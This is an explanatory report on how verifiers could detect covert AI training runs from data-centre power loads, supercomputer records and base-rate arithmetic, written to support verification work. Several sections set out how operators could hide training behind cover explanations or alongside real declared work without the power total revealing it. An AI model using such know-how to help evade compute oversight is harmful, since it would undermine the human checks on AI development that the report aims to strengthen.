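# Innocent Explanations for Large Computing Power Loads and the Evidence That Tests Them

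## Why a power reading does not reveal what the computers are doing

A large AI model is the product of a training run, a long computation in which thousands of specialised chips repeatedly make small updates to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it produces). The chips sit in a data centre, a building designed to power and cool them. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of the work. Some laws and many proposals attach duties to runs above a set number of FLOP, and they all depend on someone outside the company being able to find out that a run took place. A high power reading is not enough to show this, because a data centre can also draw a great deal of electricity while simulating the climate, mining cryptocurrency, rendering a film or answering a chatbot's customers.

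The European Union's AI Act contains one such rule. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks. Full enforcement powers begin in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Four of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) go further and would forbid training runs above a set size, with ceilings ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

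Erben and colleagues give several reasons for setting thresholds in FLOP. Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, a developer can estimate the figure before the run starts, and outsiders can in principle check it. The figure also rises with cost, so the burden falls on the richest companies. Erben and colleagues also warn that the link between training FLOP and capability has weakened as developers spend more computing after the main training phase. That is a fair objection to the thresholds, but as long as rules use them, someone has to check compliance.

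The verifier is an inspectorate, a regulator or another state. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) argues that states are much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably check, and that a warning is useful only if it comes before the cheating state gains a meaningful advantage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn general goals into concrete claims that an outsider can test. One such claim might be "this site has not trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP this year". This is a negative claim, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that checking a negative claim often requires an exhaustive search through all the ways it could be false.

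Electricity looks like a good place to start that search. People can copy data and algorithms with little trace, but computing needs physical machines, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists as both detectable and quantifiable. Every operation uses energy, so an operator who keeps quiet about what the computers do still has to power them. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat, which has to leave the building through cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. A load of tens of megawatts also usually needs a substation and a contract with a utility.

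### From the grid connection to the chip

Power typically enters a large site through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. It then passes through switchgear, and often through batteries that bridge short outages, to the racks that hold the computers. Power supplies in the racks convert it to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to about one volt. Pumps, fans and chillers also draw power, as do the ordinary processors, memory and network switches around the AI chips. A meter at the grid connection measures the site's total draw.

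AI hardware is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Each H100 accounts for about a kilowatt, including its share of the site's other power use. Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 10 MW. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) get a similar figure in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, where the simulated workload on one accelerator board draws up to 850 watts on top of a constant overhead of 250 watts.

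"Power data" can mean three different things, and a verifier may have one without the others. The first is the size of the load, which is its average draw in megawatts. A verifier can calculate this from a monthly bill or estimate it roughly from the visible cooling equipment.

The daily pattern needs readings every hour or so. An office block draws more by day than by night, while a data centre tends to draw the same around the clock. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, buildings full of refrigeration and factories with continuous processes share that flat profile, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. So the daily pattern helps to separate a data centre from an office block, but does much less to separate one kind of computing from another. (An inference service whose customers all live in one region might show a dip at night, though nothing obliges it to.)

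Measuring how power draw varies within seconds requires a meter on the site's own feed that takes several readings a second. Of the three, only this variation could directly reflect the computation, because the draw in large training runs rises and falls about once a second. Billing records do not contain it, and equipment between the chips and the meter can blur it.

### What the chips do in each kind of work

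In training, the chips pass a batch of examples through the model, work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and then exchange results so that all copies of the model receive the same update. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The exchange matters as much as the arithmetic because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized.

Inference means running a finished model, whose parameters no longer change. For each request, the chips first process the user's prompt in a short, intense burst, then produce the answer piece by piece. They handle many requests at once. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the work does not repeat at regular intervals.

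A scientific simulation divides a physical system, such as the atmosphere or a protein in water, into cells or particles. The chips use the equations of physics to calculate how each cell or particle changes over a short time step, swap values with the chips that hold its neighbours, and repeat. Researchers often run these calculations at higher precision than AI needs.

In cryptocurrency mining of the kind Bitcoin uses, a chip combines a block of transactions with a trial number, runs the result through a hash function (a formula that turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length), and checks whether the output is below a target. If it isn't, the chip tries another number. The chips hardly need to communicate with each other. Bitcoin miners use mining ASICs, which can only compute one hash function.

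Rendering turns a digital scene into pictures. The chips trace simulated rays of light to calculate the colour of each pixel, and different machines can work on different frames of a film without communicating with each other.

These are very different computations, but a joule spent on a hash and a joule spent on a training update look the same on an electricity bill. Nor does it settle the matter to know which chip is installed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power of a machine as

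P(t) = r(t) × F(t) + P₀(t)

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy that each operation costs, and P₀ everything else, such as idle draw and cooling. The meter gives P and leaves the other three unknown. The energy per operation depends on the voltage, on the number format, on where the data sit in memory and even on the values being multiplied, because these determine how many circuits switch. For an older generation of chip technology the range runs from 0.03 to 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Speed varies with format too: Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, peaks at 19.5 trillion operations per second in one common format and 624 trillion in another. A little work at a high cost per operation therefore draws the same power as a lot of work at a low cost, and no calculation can recover from the total which of the two took place.

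Even if a verifier had a perfect meter and knew that the declared work had really run, a power trace could leave room for undeclared computing. For the A100, the worst-case estimate of that room was 116% of what the machine could do in its declared number format, so the trace would set no limit at all. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it sets every unknown to the value that most helps a cheat, whether or not a real machine could reach all those values together. It is still a reason not to infer FLOP directly from a power reading.

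### Converting megawatts into FLOP

Converting a power reading into an amount of computation is simple if we assume the hardware and the kind of work. For example, 10,000 H100-class chips might each have a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number formats common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so we can assume they achieve 40% of that peak.

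10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

At 10 MW, the run uses about 7 gigawatt-hours. Ten times the chips, at 100 MW, finish 10^26 FLOP in the same 29 days. Put as a rule of thumb, one megawatt for one day buys about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the European threshold corresponds to about 290 megawatt-days. The time to reach each threshold, on the same assumptions, is:

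| Chips (H100-class) | Power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

The times in the table depend on assumptions about the chips. Every time doubles if the chips run at 20% of peak speed, and shortens if they do more work per joule. PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines let developers make a similar estimate of training compute from their hardware use, but developers know how many chips ran, for how long and how efficiently. Wasil and colleagues think an outsider who measures a site's energy could still approximate its FLOP reasonably well, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations.

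Estimating computation from power draw assumes that the site is full of AI chips. A 10 MW hall of mining ASICs performs almost no floating-point operations, and 10 MW of H100s running inference perform many without training anything. The table shows what a site of a given size could have done in a given time if it held H100-class chips and used all of them for one training run.

### Three questions about one site

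A verifier who has found a 10 MW load needs to know whether it is a large computing site, what hardware is in it, and what that hardware is doing. Power data help most with the first question. Harack and colleagues judge that coarse power signatures show very little about the computations but can help to expose data centres that a state has failed to disclose. Cooling equipment and building plans also help to identify such sites. Workload classification means finding out what the hardware is doing from physical or software signals, without reading the code or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of using power draw to distinguish AI development from deployment.

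The declared use of a site is the operator's own account of what its computers do, and most declared uses are presumably true. A cover explanation is one that would account for the power draw but is false or incomplete. An operator who offers one has already conceded that the site exists and is full of computers, so the falsehood concerns the hardware, the work, or both, and the evidence needed to expose it depends on which. An operator who passes off a training site as a Bitcoin mine has to misstate the hardware, because mining ASICs cannot train a model, and an inspector can detect this by looking inside the machines. An operator who passes it off as an inference service can describe every chip truthfully and misstate only the work, since the same chips do both jobs. Even the account of the work may be partly true, if half the chips really do serve customers. Supercomputers and rendering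 farms can also hold chips suitable for training, so an accurate inventory may not show whether a site declared as one of these is being used for training.

### Watching from outside and having access

How well a verifier can answer these questions depends on whether the operator, or the state behind it, grants access. Satellite images need nobody's consent, but sources differ on electricity data. Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among the methods a state can use alone, though one of the routes they have in mind is obtaining grid data through espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten say it needs the utility's cooperation, which a rival state's utility may well refuse. The second view seems safer to plan on. An outside verifier should expect to know the rough size of a load and perhaps its daily pattern, but rarely anything that happens within a second.

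A verifier who is allowed to put a meter on the site's power feed can record fast variation in the power draw. One who may also enter the site can count the chips, and one who may re-run the declared work can measure how much energy it should use. In calculations by Kimpson and colleagues, information of this last kind, under the tightest restrictions they considered, reduced the computing that a power trace could not rule out from 116% of declared capacity to 5.9%. The calculations already assumed a perfect meter, so the improvement came from knowing more about the work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly says that tamper-detecting meters fitted to existing machines could verify how much energy each chip uses over time, but not what the chip is computing.

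The fullest access would be to the operator's own records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing in GPU-hours (one graphics chip working for one hour) and mark each entry with the chip type and the purpose, such as research or inference for customers. If the log was complete and accurate, a verifier could read from it what the hardware was doing instead of inferring it. Dean and Larsen do not assume that it would be. They consider the basic version of their scheme too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, but think further auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

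## What the size of a load can and cannot rule out

A site's average power draw limits how much it can have computed. On the same assumptions as before, one megawatt sustained for a year yields about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a site that draws less than about 0.8 MW could not have crossed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a year on its own. For 10^26 FLOP the minimum is about 8 MW, and a run that has to finish in 90 days needs about four times as much power. More energy-efficient chips lower these minimums, as does spreading a run over several sites.

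A minimum load size lets a verifier set aside most of the buildings connected to a grid. Nobody has a complete list of the sites above that minimum, so it is not known exactly how many remain.

### Counts of large data centres

Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated in *Compute at Scale*, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres with a power capacity above 10 MW. They estimated that 110 to 225 of these were above 100 MW. To get that figure, they added up the data centres that large technology companies report and checked the result against the industry's worldwide electricity use. They used it to estimate the number of sites between 10 and 100 MW, which an industry expert told them only was probably the right order of magnitude.

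Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. Their reference points are commercial directories of colocation sites, where companies rent space for their own machines. Assuming that colocation makes up 40% of the total, they get about 5,500 data centres worldwide from one directory and about 21,000 from another. But that 40% appears to be a share of the world's hardware, not of its buildings. Most data centres that companies run for themselves are about a tenth the size of a colocation site, so there could be many more small sites than these figures suggest. Pilz and Heim also expected the directories to miss a significant number of sites, especially small company sites and those in China.

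These figures predate most of the recent AI construction. The closest newer counts cover only hyperscale operators, the cloud and internet companies with the largest data-centre fleets, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases* counts 1,136 large hyperscale data centres at the end of 2024, and its *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 a year later. Those 1,360 sites account for 48% of the world's data-centre capacity. Synergy counts sites by type of operator, not by megawatts, so its numbers do not directly update those from 2023. But if most of the 1,360 sites exceed 10 MW, hyperscale operators alone now have about as many sites of that size as the top of Pilz and Heim's range for all operators.

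The number is still rising quickly. Hyperscale capacity grew by 36% in a year, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026). The group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026), which covers every kind of operator, lists almost 1,500 large data centres that companies plan to open. Almost half are in the United States, where they would add around 45 gigawatts, an average of about 60 MW per site before cooling. A verifier who treats every load above 10 MW as unusual will soon be flagging a very large number of loads.

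Official registers are still too incomplete for a verifier to treat an unregistered data centre as suspicious. EU law requires data centres with a power demand above 500 kW to report publicly, according to the European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres*. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* reports that about 770 sites had taken part when the Commission assessed the first round of reports, or roughly 36% of the estimated 2,000 or more that qualified. Presumably very few of the operators that did not report were hiding anything.

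A site's power capacity is also only a rough guide to the computing hardware inside. Pilz and Heim count the most power a site can draw, but hardware rarely runs at its maximum. Cooling and other supporting equipment typically take between 10% and 40% of the power. Using the maximum power rating of Nvidia's eight-chip server, they calculate that a typical new 20 MW data centre could hold about 16,000 H100s. At one kilowatt per chip, the same site would hold 20,000. Only a small fraction of large data centres hold a large AI cluster, although that fraction has presumably grown since 2023.

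### What a steady load blends into

A verifier has to search through other electricity users as well as data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten consider three sizes of load and what else draws a similar amount of electricity around the clock at each size.

A utility can easily see a 10 MW load in its records. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants draw that much continuously, as do some large hospital and university campuses. The United States alone also has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw far more. The size of a load can therefore show that a substantial operation is there, but it can't identify that operation as AI.

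A 1 MW load could belong to a hotel, large hospital, supermarket or cold-storage warehouse as well as a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between roughly 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above 1 MW, taking one figure from each of Pilz and Heim's ranges. Strictly, the lower end should be 335, because the range for sites above 10 MW starts there. Either range is too wide for planning inspections.

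A 0.1 MW load, enough for about 100 H100s, is typical of a mid-sized commercial customer, and the United States has millions of those. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an outside observer cannot distinguish such a site by its power draw.

The level at which a rule sets its FLOP threshold therefore decides how hard the search is. A limit of 10^26 FLOP a year confines a single-site search to loads above about 8 MW, where there are perhaps a few thousand candidates. A limit of 10^24 FLOP brings the minimum down to about 0.08 MW, where size rules out almost nothing. (A site with its own generators may not appear in the utility's records at any size.)

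### Why a good test can still flag mostly innocent sites

Suppose a verifier has a list of 1,000 large computing sites, and five of them are hiding a training run, a base rate of 0.5%. The verifier tests each site using some measurement of its power feed. The test flags 99% of the sites that are hiding a run and wrongly flags 3% of the sites that aren't. Both rates would be very good.

The test will flag almost all of the five (4.95 on average). It will also flag 3% of the 995 innocent sites, or about 30. So of the 35 or so flagged sites, the share that is guilty is

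4.95 ÷ (4.95 + 29.85) = 14%

About 30 of the 35 flagged operators have done nothing wrong. The test is still useful because it narrows the search from 1,000 sites to 35 and raises the chance that a site under examination is guilty from 0.5% to 14%. But a flag at this stage is only a reason to look more closely, and the verifier should not treat it as a finding of guilt.

If the verifier then applies a second, independent test of the same quality to the flagged sites, 99% of the guilty ones and 3% of the innocent ones fail it too. That leaves 4.90 guilty sites and 0.90 innocent ones, so about 85% of the sites that fail both tests are guilty.

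Independence here means that, among innocent sites, failing one test makes a site no more likely to fail the other, and that the same holds among guilty sites. If the tests tend to make the same mistakes, the benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose the second test flags half of the innocent sites that the first one flagged, instead of 3%. About 15 innocent sites then remain alongside the 4.90 guilty ones, so only 25% of the remaining sites are guilty. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

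| Sites hiding a run, per 1,000 | Guilty share after one test | After two independent tests | After two tests that share half their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 52% | 6% |
| 5 | 14% | 85% | 25% |
| 50 | 63% | 98% | 77% |

The result depends heavily on the base rate, and nobody knows its true value. The base rate also differs between kinds of site, so a verifier should not apply one for AI data centres to supercomputers or mines.

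Tests are often not independent, because one innocent feature of a site can trigger several of them. For example, a laboratory might run a large climate simulation on thousands of AI chips. The chips work in step and exchange results at regular intervals, so the laboratory's power draw might rise and fall much as it does in training. An inventory would show chips suitable for training, and an inspection would show the fast internal network that training needs. All three results follow from the fact that the laboratory runs one large synchronised calculation, so multiplying them together as if they were independent would make an honest laboratory look almost certainly guilty.

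Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent, because a site that looks like an ordinary building may still have an unusual power draw, and vice versa. This is a reasonable argument for combining them to find undeclared data centres. A paper mill, for example, may draw the same steady load as a data centre but doesn't look like one from above. But the two are closely linked when the question is whether a known data centre is training a model. An innocent 50 MW data centre will have both a large steady load and the cooling equipment to carry away its heat, so a verifier who treats these as two separate signs of training is counting the same fact twice.

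Two analyses of the same meter readings are both affected if the meter is faulty, and two documents written by the operator both depend on the operator's honesty. Tests can also fail together at a guilty site, because an operator who has prepared for one test has probably thought about the others. Combining pieces of evidence helps most when their false alarms have different causes. A climate laboratory's power readings may resemble those of a training site, but the laboratory should also have scientists who applied for computing time and published their results.

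By the same arithmetic, the test is much better at clearing sites. In the example, about 965 sites pass the first test, including an average of only 0.05 guilty sites, or one in 19,000. But this depends on the 99% detection rate. If the test catches only half of the operators who try to hide a run, an average of 2.5 guilty sites pass, and passing lowers the probability of guilt only from 0.5% to 0.26%. A detection rate measured on operators with nothing to hide is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a pass indicates innocence.

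The number of false alarms also grows with the number of sites searched. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, a search of 1,325 sites produces about 40 false alarms, and a search of 30,000 produces about 900.

### How much undeclared work a known total leaves room for

The calculation so far assumes that a site is either training a model or doing its declared work. A site can also do both, running exactly the work its operator declares and training a model with the rest of its capacity. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared computing a power reading could fail to rule out in that case. They start from the relation given earlier, in which power equals the energy per operation times the rate of operations, plus overhead.

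The symbol β stands for the largest amount of undeclared computation that the measured total cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could have done in the same period in its declared number format. If β is 0.25, a quarter of that capacity could have gone to undeclared computation without the total looking wrong.

Over a whole period, the total energy is the sum of three parts:

energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (undeclared operations × energy per undeclared operation) + overhead

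The verifier knows the total and the number of declared operations. For the energy per declared operation and for the overhead, the verifier has only a plausible range. An honest operator might be at the top of both ranges, so the verifier has to accept any total up to that level. If the declared work in fact cost less, the difference is energy that nobody can account for. Dividing this difference by the lowest energy an undeclared operation could need gives the largest number of operations it could have paid for. As a share of the machine's capacity, this energy limit is

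β_energy = h × s + b

where

- h is the utilisation, meaning the declared work as a share of the machine's capacity;
- s is the relative cost spread, or the gap between the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, divided by the lowest energy per undeclared operation;
- b is the overhead term, or the uncertainty in the overhead energy, divided by the energy needed to fill the whole capacity with the cheapest undeclared operations.

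Undeclared work also needs time on the machine, which the declared work has partly used up. The capacity limit is

β_capacity = (1 − h) × γ

where γ is the chip's peak speed in the number format of the undeclared work, divided by its peak speed in the declared format. If both use the same format, γ is 1. The undeclared work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two.

If a machine has a utilisation of 0.5, a relative cost spread of 0.4 and an overhead term of 0.05, and both kinds of work use the same format, the energy limit is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.25 and the capacity limit is 0.5. β is the smaller of the two, 0.25, so the power total cannot rule out undeclared work equal to a quarter of the machine's capacity.

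Hidden work is hardest for the verifier to rule out when a machine is partly busy with real work. At a utilisation of 0.1, β is only 0.09. It rises to a maximum of 0.32 at a utilisation of about 0.68, then falls to 0.10 at 0.9 and to zero when the machine is full. Up to a point, more legitimate work leaves more room for hidden work, because the verifier is unsure how much each declared operation contributes to the reading, and these uncertainties add up. A nearly idle machine has little declared work to explain a high reading, while a full one has no time for hidden work.

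Watching for longer doesn't help with this. It averages out random meter errors, but the uncertainty about how much energy each operation uses stays the same. β therefore doesn't change, and the absolute amount of computation it represents grows every day.

### What narrows the limit

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 chips. The number format made the most difference, with the highest-energy format using 13.5 times as much as the lowest. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a factof almost two. The location of the data in memory changed it by only 4%, but would probably matter more for work that spends most of its time moving data.

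The earlier worst-case estimate of 116% corresponds to a β of 1.16 and already assumes that the verifier has checked the declared number format. With a common 16-bit format, the plausible energy per declared operation ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, and an undeclared operation could use as little as 0.51. The relative energy spread is therefore about 2.1, and uncertainty in the overhead adds about 0.26. The worst case occurs at 42% utilisation. β can exceed 1 because the calculation lets the undeclared work use a format in which the chip is twice as fast.

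The figure of 1.16 is also pessimistic because it assumes published peak speeds that real software does not reach. At the speeds Kimpson and colleagues achieved, it would be 0.91. They also looked for a lower limit by experiment, and showed that undeclared work equal to 41% of declared capacity could go unnoticed in the energy total. The true figure for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is far too large for a verifier to rule out a training run.

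The limit falls as the verifier learns more about the work or can justify more assumptions about it. Each row of the table includes the knowledge and assumptions from the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The total energy, and that the declared number format is correct | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work needs, from re-running it under the same conditions | 0.34 |
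| Undeclared operations cost at least as much as in two language-model workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was active throughout, which narrows the range for overhead | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work makes the largest difference because it replaces a wide range of possible values for the energy per operation with a measurement. But the verifier needs to know the clock speed at the operator's site, which no verifier can yet determine. The chip's voltage changes with its clock speed, and a plausible 10% variation in voltage either way changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Without the clock speed, the verifier can't transfer the measurement, and β stays near 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but nobody has shown this working as a verification tool. The β of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's and the operator's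 hardware differ by only a few per cent in energy use. Four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, but chips from different makers might differ more, and β would then be about 0.54.

The last two rows rest mostly on assumptions about what an operator would do. It is reasonable to assume that someone secretly training a language model runs workloads like those Kimpson and colleagues measured, but they tested only two configurations and don't claim that all useful computing uses as much power. A weaker assumption is that the undeclared work uses the same 16-bit format as the declared work, as serious training very likely would. This assumption alone lowers the 1.16 to 0.66, or the 0.34 to 0.23.

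Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. Measuring the overhead directly with a trusted on-site instrument would cut the figure to about 0.03.

Every one of these figures depends on what Kimpson and colleagues call a trusted declaration, the assumption that the declared work really took place. This assumption excludes some of the cover explanations a verifier would most want to test. If an operator claims to serve a million chatbot users and serves none, the energy the verifier has set aside for those users is available for something else, and β does not measure how much. The formula applies only when an operator adds hidden work to real declared work. Kimpson and colleagues leave checking the declaration to other methods, so a verifier needs separate evidence that the declared work happened before using the formula.

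There is also a difference between a small share and a small amount. Thresholds are in absolute FLOP, while β is a fraction of the machine. Suppose the tightest value, 0.059, held for a whole site with 100,000 H100-class chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The computing that the verifier could not exclude would be

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.059 = 5.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second

which is enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days. At a site with 1,000 such chips, it would take more than five years. The same quality of evidence that would settle the question for a 1 MW site might thus leave it open for a 100 MW one.

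That example extrapolates beyond the measurements. Kimpson and colleagues derived the limit for a single device, and nobody has extended it to a site where thousands of chips share power equipment and cooling. They read the energy from a counter built into the chip, whereas a meter on the site's power feed would also record conversion losses and cooling, which adds to the uncertainty about overhead. They also used only the total energy over a period, not the variation within it, which could help show what kind of work ran.

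## Records of national scientific supercomputers

The limit on undeclared computing assumes that the declared work took place. Outsiders can check this better at national scientific supercomputers than at most large computing sites, because the laboratories publish a lot about their machines, users and results. But these machines also provide strong cover for undeclared work, since most can train large AI models and several are openly used for it.

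### What the public record contains

TOP500 is a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, published every June and November. Operators voluntarily submit results from a benchmark called High Performance Linpack (HPL), which measures how fast a machine solves a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Speeds at this level are usually given in exaflop/s (10^18 FLOP per second). The table gives figures for five machines from the June list of TOP500 (2026), with chip counts calculated from the ranking's other data.

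| Machine | Laboratory | Main chip | Number of chips | Power | HPL speed (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US | AMD MI300A | 45,000 | 29.7 MW | 1.81 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | AMD MI250X | 38,400 | 24.6 MW | 1.35 |
| Aurora | Argonne, US | Intel Data Center GPU Max | 63,700 | 38.7 MW | 1.01 |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 23,500 | 15.8 MW | 1.00 |
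| Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Nvidia GH200 | 10,400 | 7.1 MW | 0.43 |

The power figures describe the benchmark run, so a machine's average draw over a year may be quite different. The chip counts have to be calculated because TOP500 lists only "cores", a total that combines the processing units of ordinary processors and of accelerators (chips that do many calculations in parallel). Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide* says that each node, the basic unit of the machine, has one 64-core processor and four MI250X accelerators with 220 compute units each, or 944 cores in all. Dividing Frontier's 9,066,176 listed cores by 944 gives exactly 9,604 nodes.

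The guide lists 9,856 nodes for the full machine, while Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* lists about 9,400, probably because one page is older than the other. The gap between these official counts is about 1,800 accelerators at one of the best-documented computers in the world, so a verifier should expect discrepancies of this size at honest sites.

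Laboratories also publish who gets to use the machines. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora in an annual competition, and publishes each project's title, lead researcher and allowance in node-hours (one node working for one hour). For JUPITER, a presentation hosted by ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, shows 18 German and 15 European early-access projects, three of them on climate and weather. Researchers normally name the machine in the resulting papers, so a verifier can follow a project from award to publication. This works better for older projects, because papers can appear years after the computing. Some honest projects never produce a paper at all.

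Job logs are more detailed. Every supercomputer has a scheduler, a program that assigns nodes to jobs, and its log records how many nodes each job used and for how long. One public example, the *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026), covers a year of work and also includes each job's peak memory and how much data it wrote to disk. According to the same paper, other public logs often cover too short a period, are out of date, or leave out fields such as memory use.

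Frontier's job logs are not public, according to *HPC Digital Twins for Evaluating Scheduling Policies* (2025), which used a proprietary set. The paper found public data for four other machines, including Japan's Fugaku, though the data for the French machine Adastra cover only 15 days. Some of these datasets include power readings for each job, typically every 15 or 20 seconds. That is too infrequent to show a training run's iteration cadence, the rise and fall in power about once a second. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) has sufficiently frequent readings, taken from every GPU ten times a second, so a research centre can evidently collect and publish such data. However, all of these logs come from the operators, and a project name in a log shows only the declared use.

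### Why research is a strong cover explanation

The accelerators that make simulations fast are also good at training AI models. TOP500's second benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets machines do most of their calculations in the shorter number formats that AI uses. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists El Capitan at 16.7 exaflop/s on this test, 9.2 times its speed on the standard one, Aurora at 11.6 exaflop/s and Frontier at 11.4.

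The laboratories are open about AI training on their machines. Frontier's user guide includes advice on which 16-bit format to use when training models. insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025) reports that JUPITER, in Germany, is meant for training the largest AI models as well as for simulation. Finding AI chips and training software at such a site therefore only confirms what the operator has already declared.

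Several laboratories have trained large models in public. In 2025 the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a fully open language model trained on Alps. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so we can estimate the size of the run:

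6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is almost two-thirds of the European threshold, and it used up to 4,096 chips, about 40% of a machine that draws 7 MW.

In the United States, Argonne's AuroraGPT project uses Aurora to train models for scientific work, starting at about 7 billion parameters. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash et al., 2023) tests how efficiently Frontier can train models of up to a trillion parameters, without training the largest to completion. The Chinese work on the new Sunway supercomputer was also mainly a demonstration. *BaGuaLu* (2022) reports training a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than one exaflop/s, and being able to handle one with 174 trillion. These parameter counts are a poor guide to the amount of training. At one exaflop/s, it would take about 116 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

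A US executive order of November 2025 set up the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up research with AI. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that the order calls for training scientific models on federal data and for AI agents that test hypotheses. The programme's first dedicated supercomputer, Lux at Oak Ridge, entered the ranking in November 2026 at number 14. It has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X accelerators and a peak speed of 20 exaflop/s in the 8-bit format used for some AI training. A larger Oak Ridge machine, Discovery, is due in 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

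Lux supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year. About half go to the Genesis Mission and the rest to AMD, which makes the chips. If Lux's peak speed in a 16-bit format is half its 8-bit peak, and training achieves 40% of that, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take the whole machine about 29 days. AMD's share of the annual node-hours would then be enough for about five such runs. Outsiders can't tell from the split what AMD does with its share, so Lux is harder to check than a machine whose users all compete for time with published proposals.

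### How much of Frontier a large training run would need

We can estimate how long a 10^25 FLOP training run would take on Frontier from its mixed-precision benchmark result. Training a model is less efficient than solving one large set of equations, so we assume it reaches half the benchmark speed.

11.4 × 10^18 × 0.5 = 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (5.7 × 10^18) = 1.75 million seconds, or about 20 days

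Dash and colleagues achieved 32% to 38% of the chips' peak speed in their tests, which would give a similar or slightly longer time if it held across the machine. So the run would take all of Frontier for about three weeks, a quarter of it for 81 days, or a tenth for nearly seven months. In each case it would use about 4.7 million node-hours, or 5.6% of what the machine can supply in a year. (The 1,800 accelerators by which the two official counts differ would need about 14 months.)

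At Frontier's 24.6 MW, the run uses about 500 megawatt-days, compared with 290 for the H100-class chips assumed earlier, so a verifier who applied the H100 rule to Frontier would overestimate what it could have computed. By the same method, the run would take about 14 days on all of El Capitan and 20 on Aurora. JUPITER and Alps use GH200 chips, each of which contains an H100-class accelerator. Under the earlier assumption of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, the run would take about 12 days on JUPITER and 28 on Alps.

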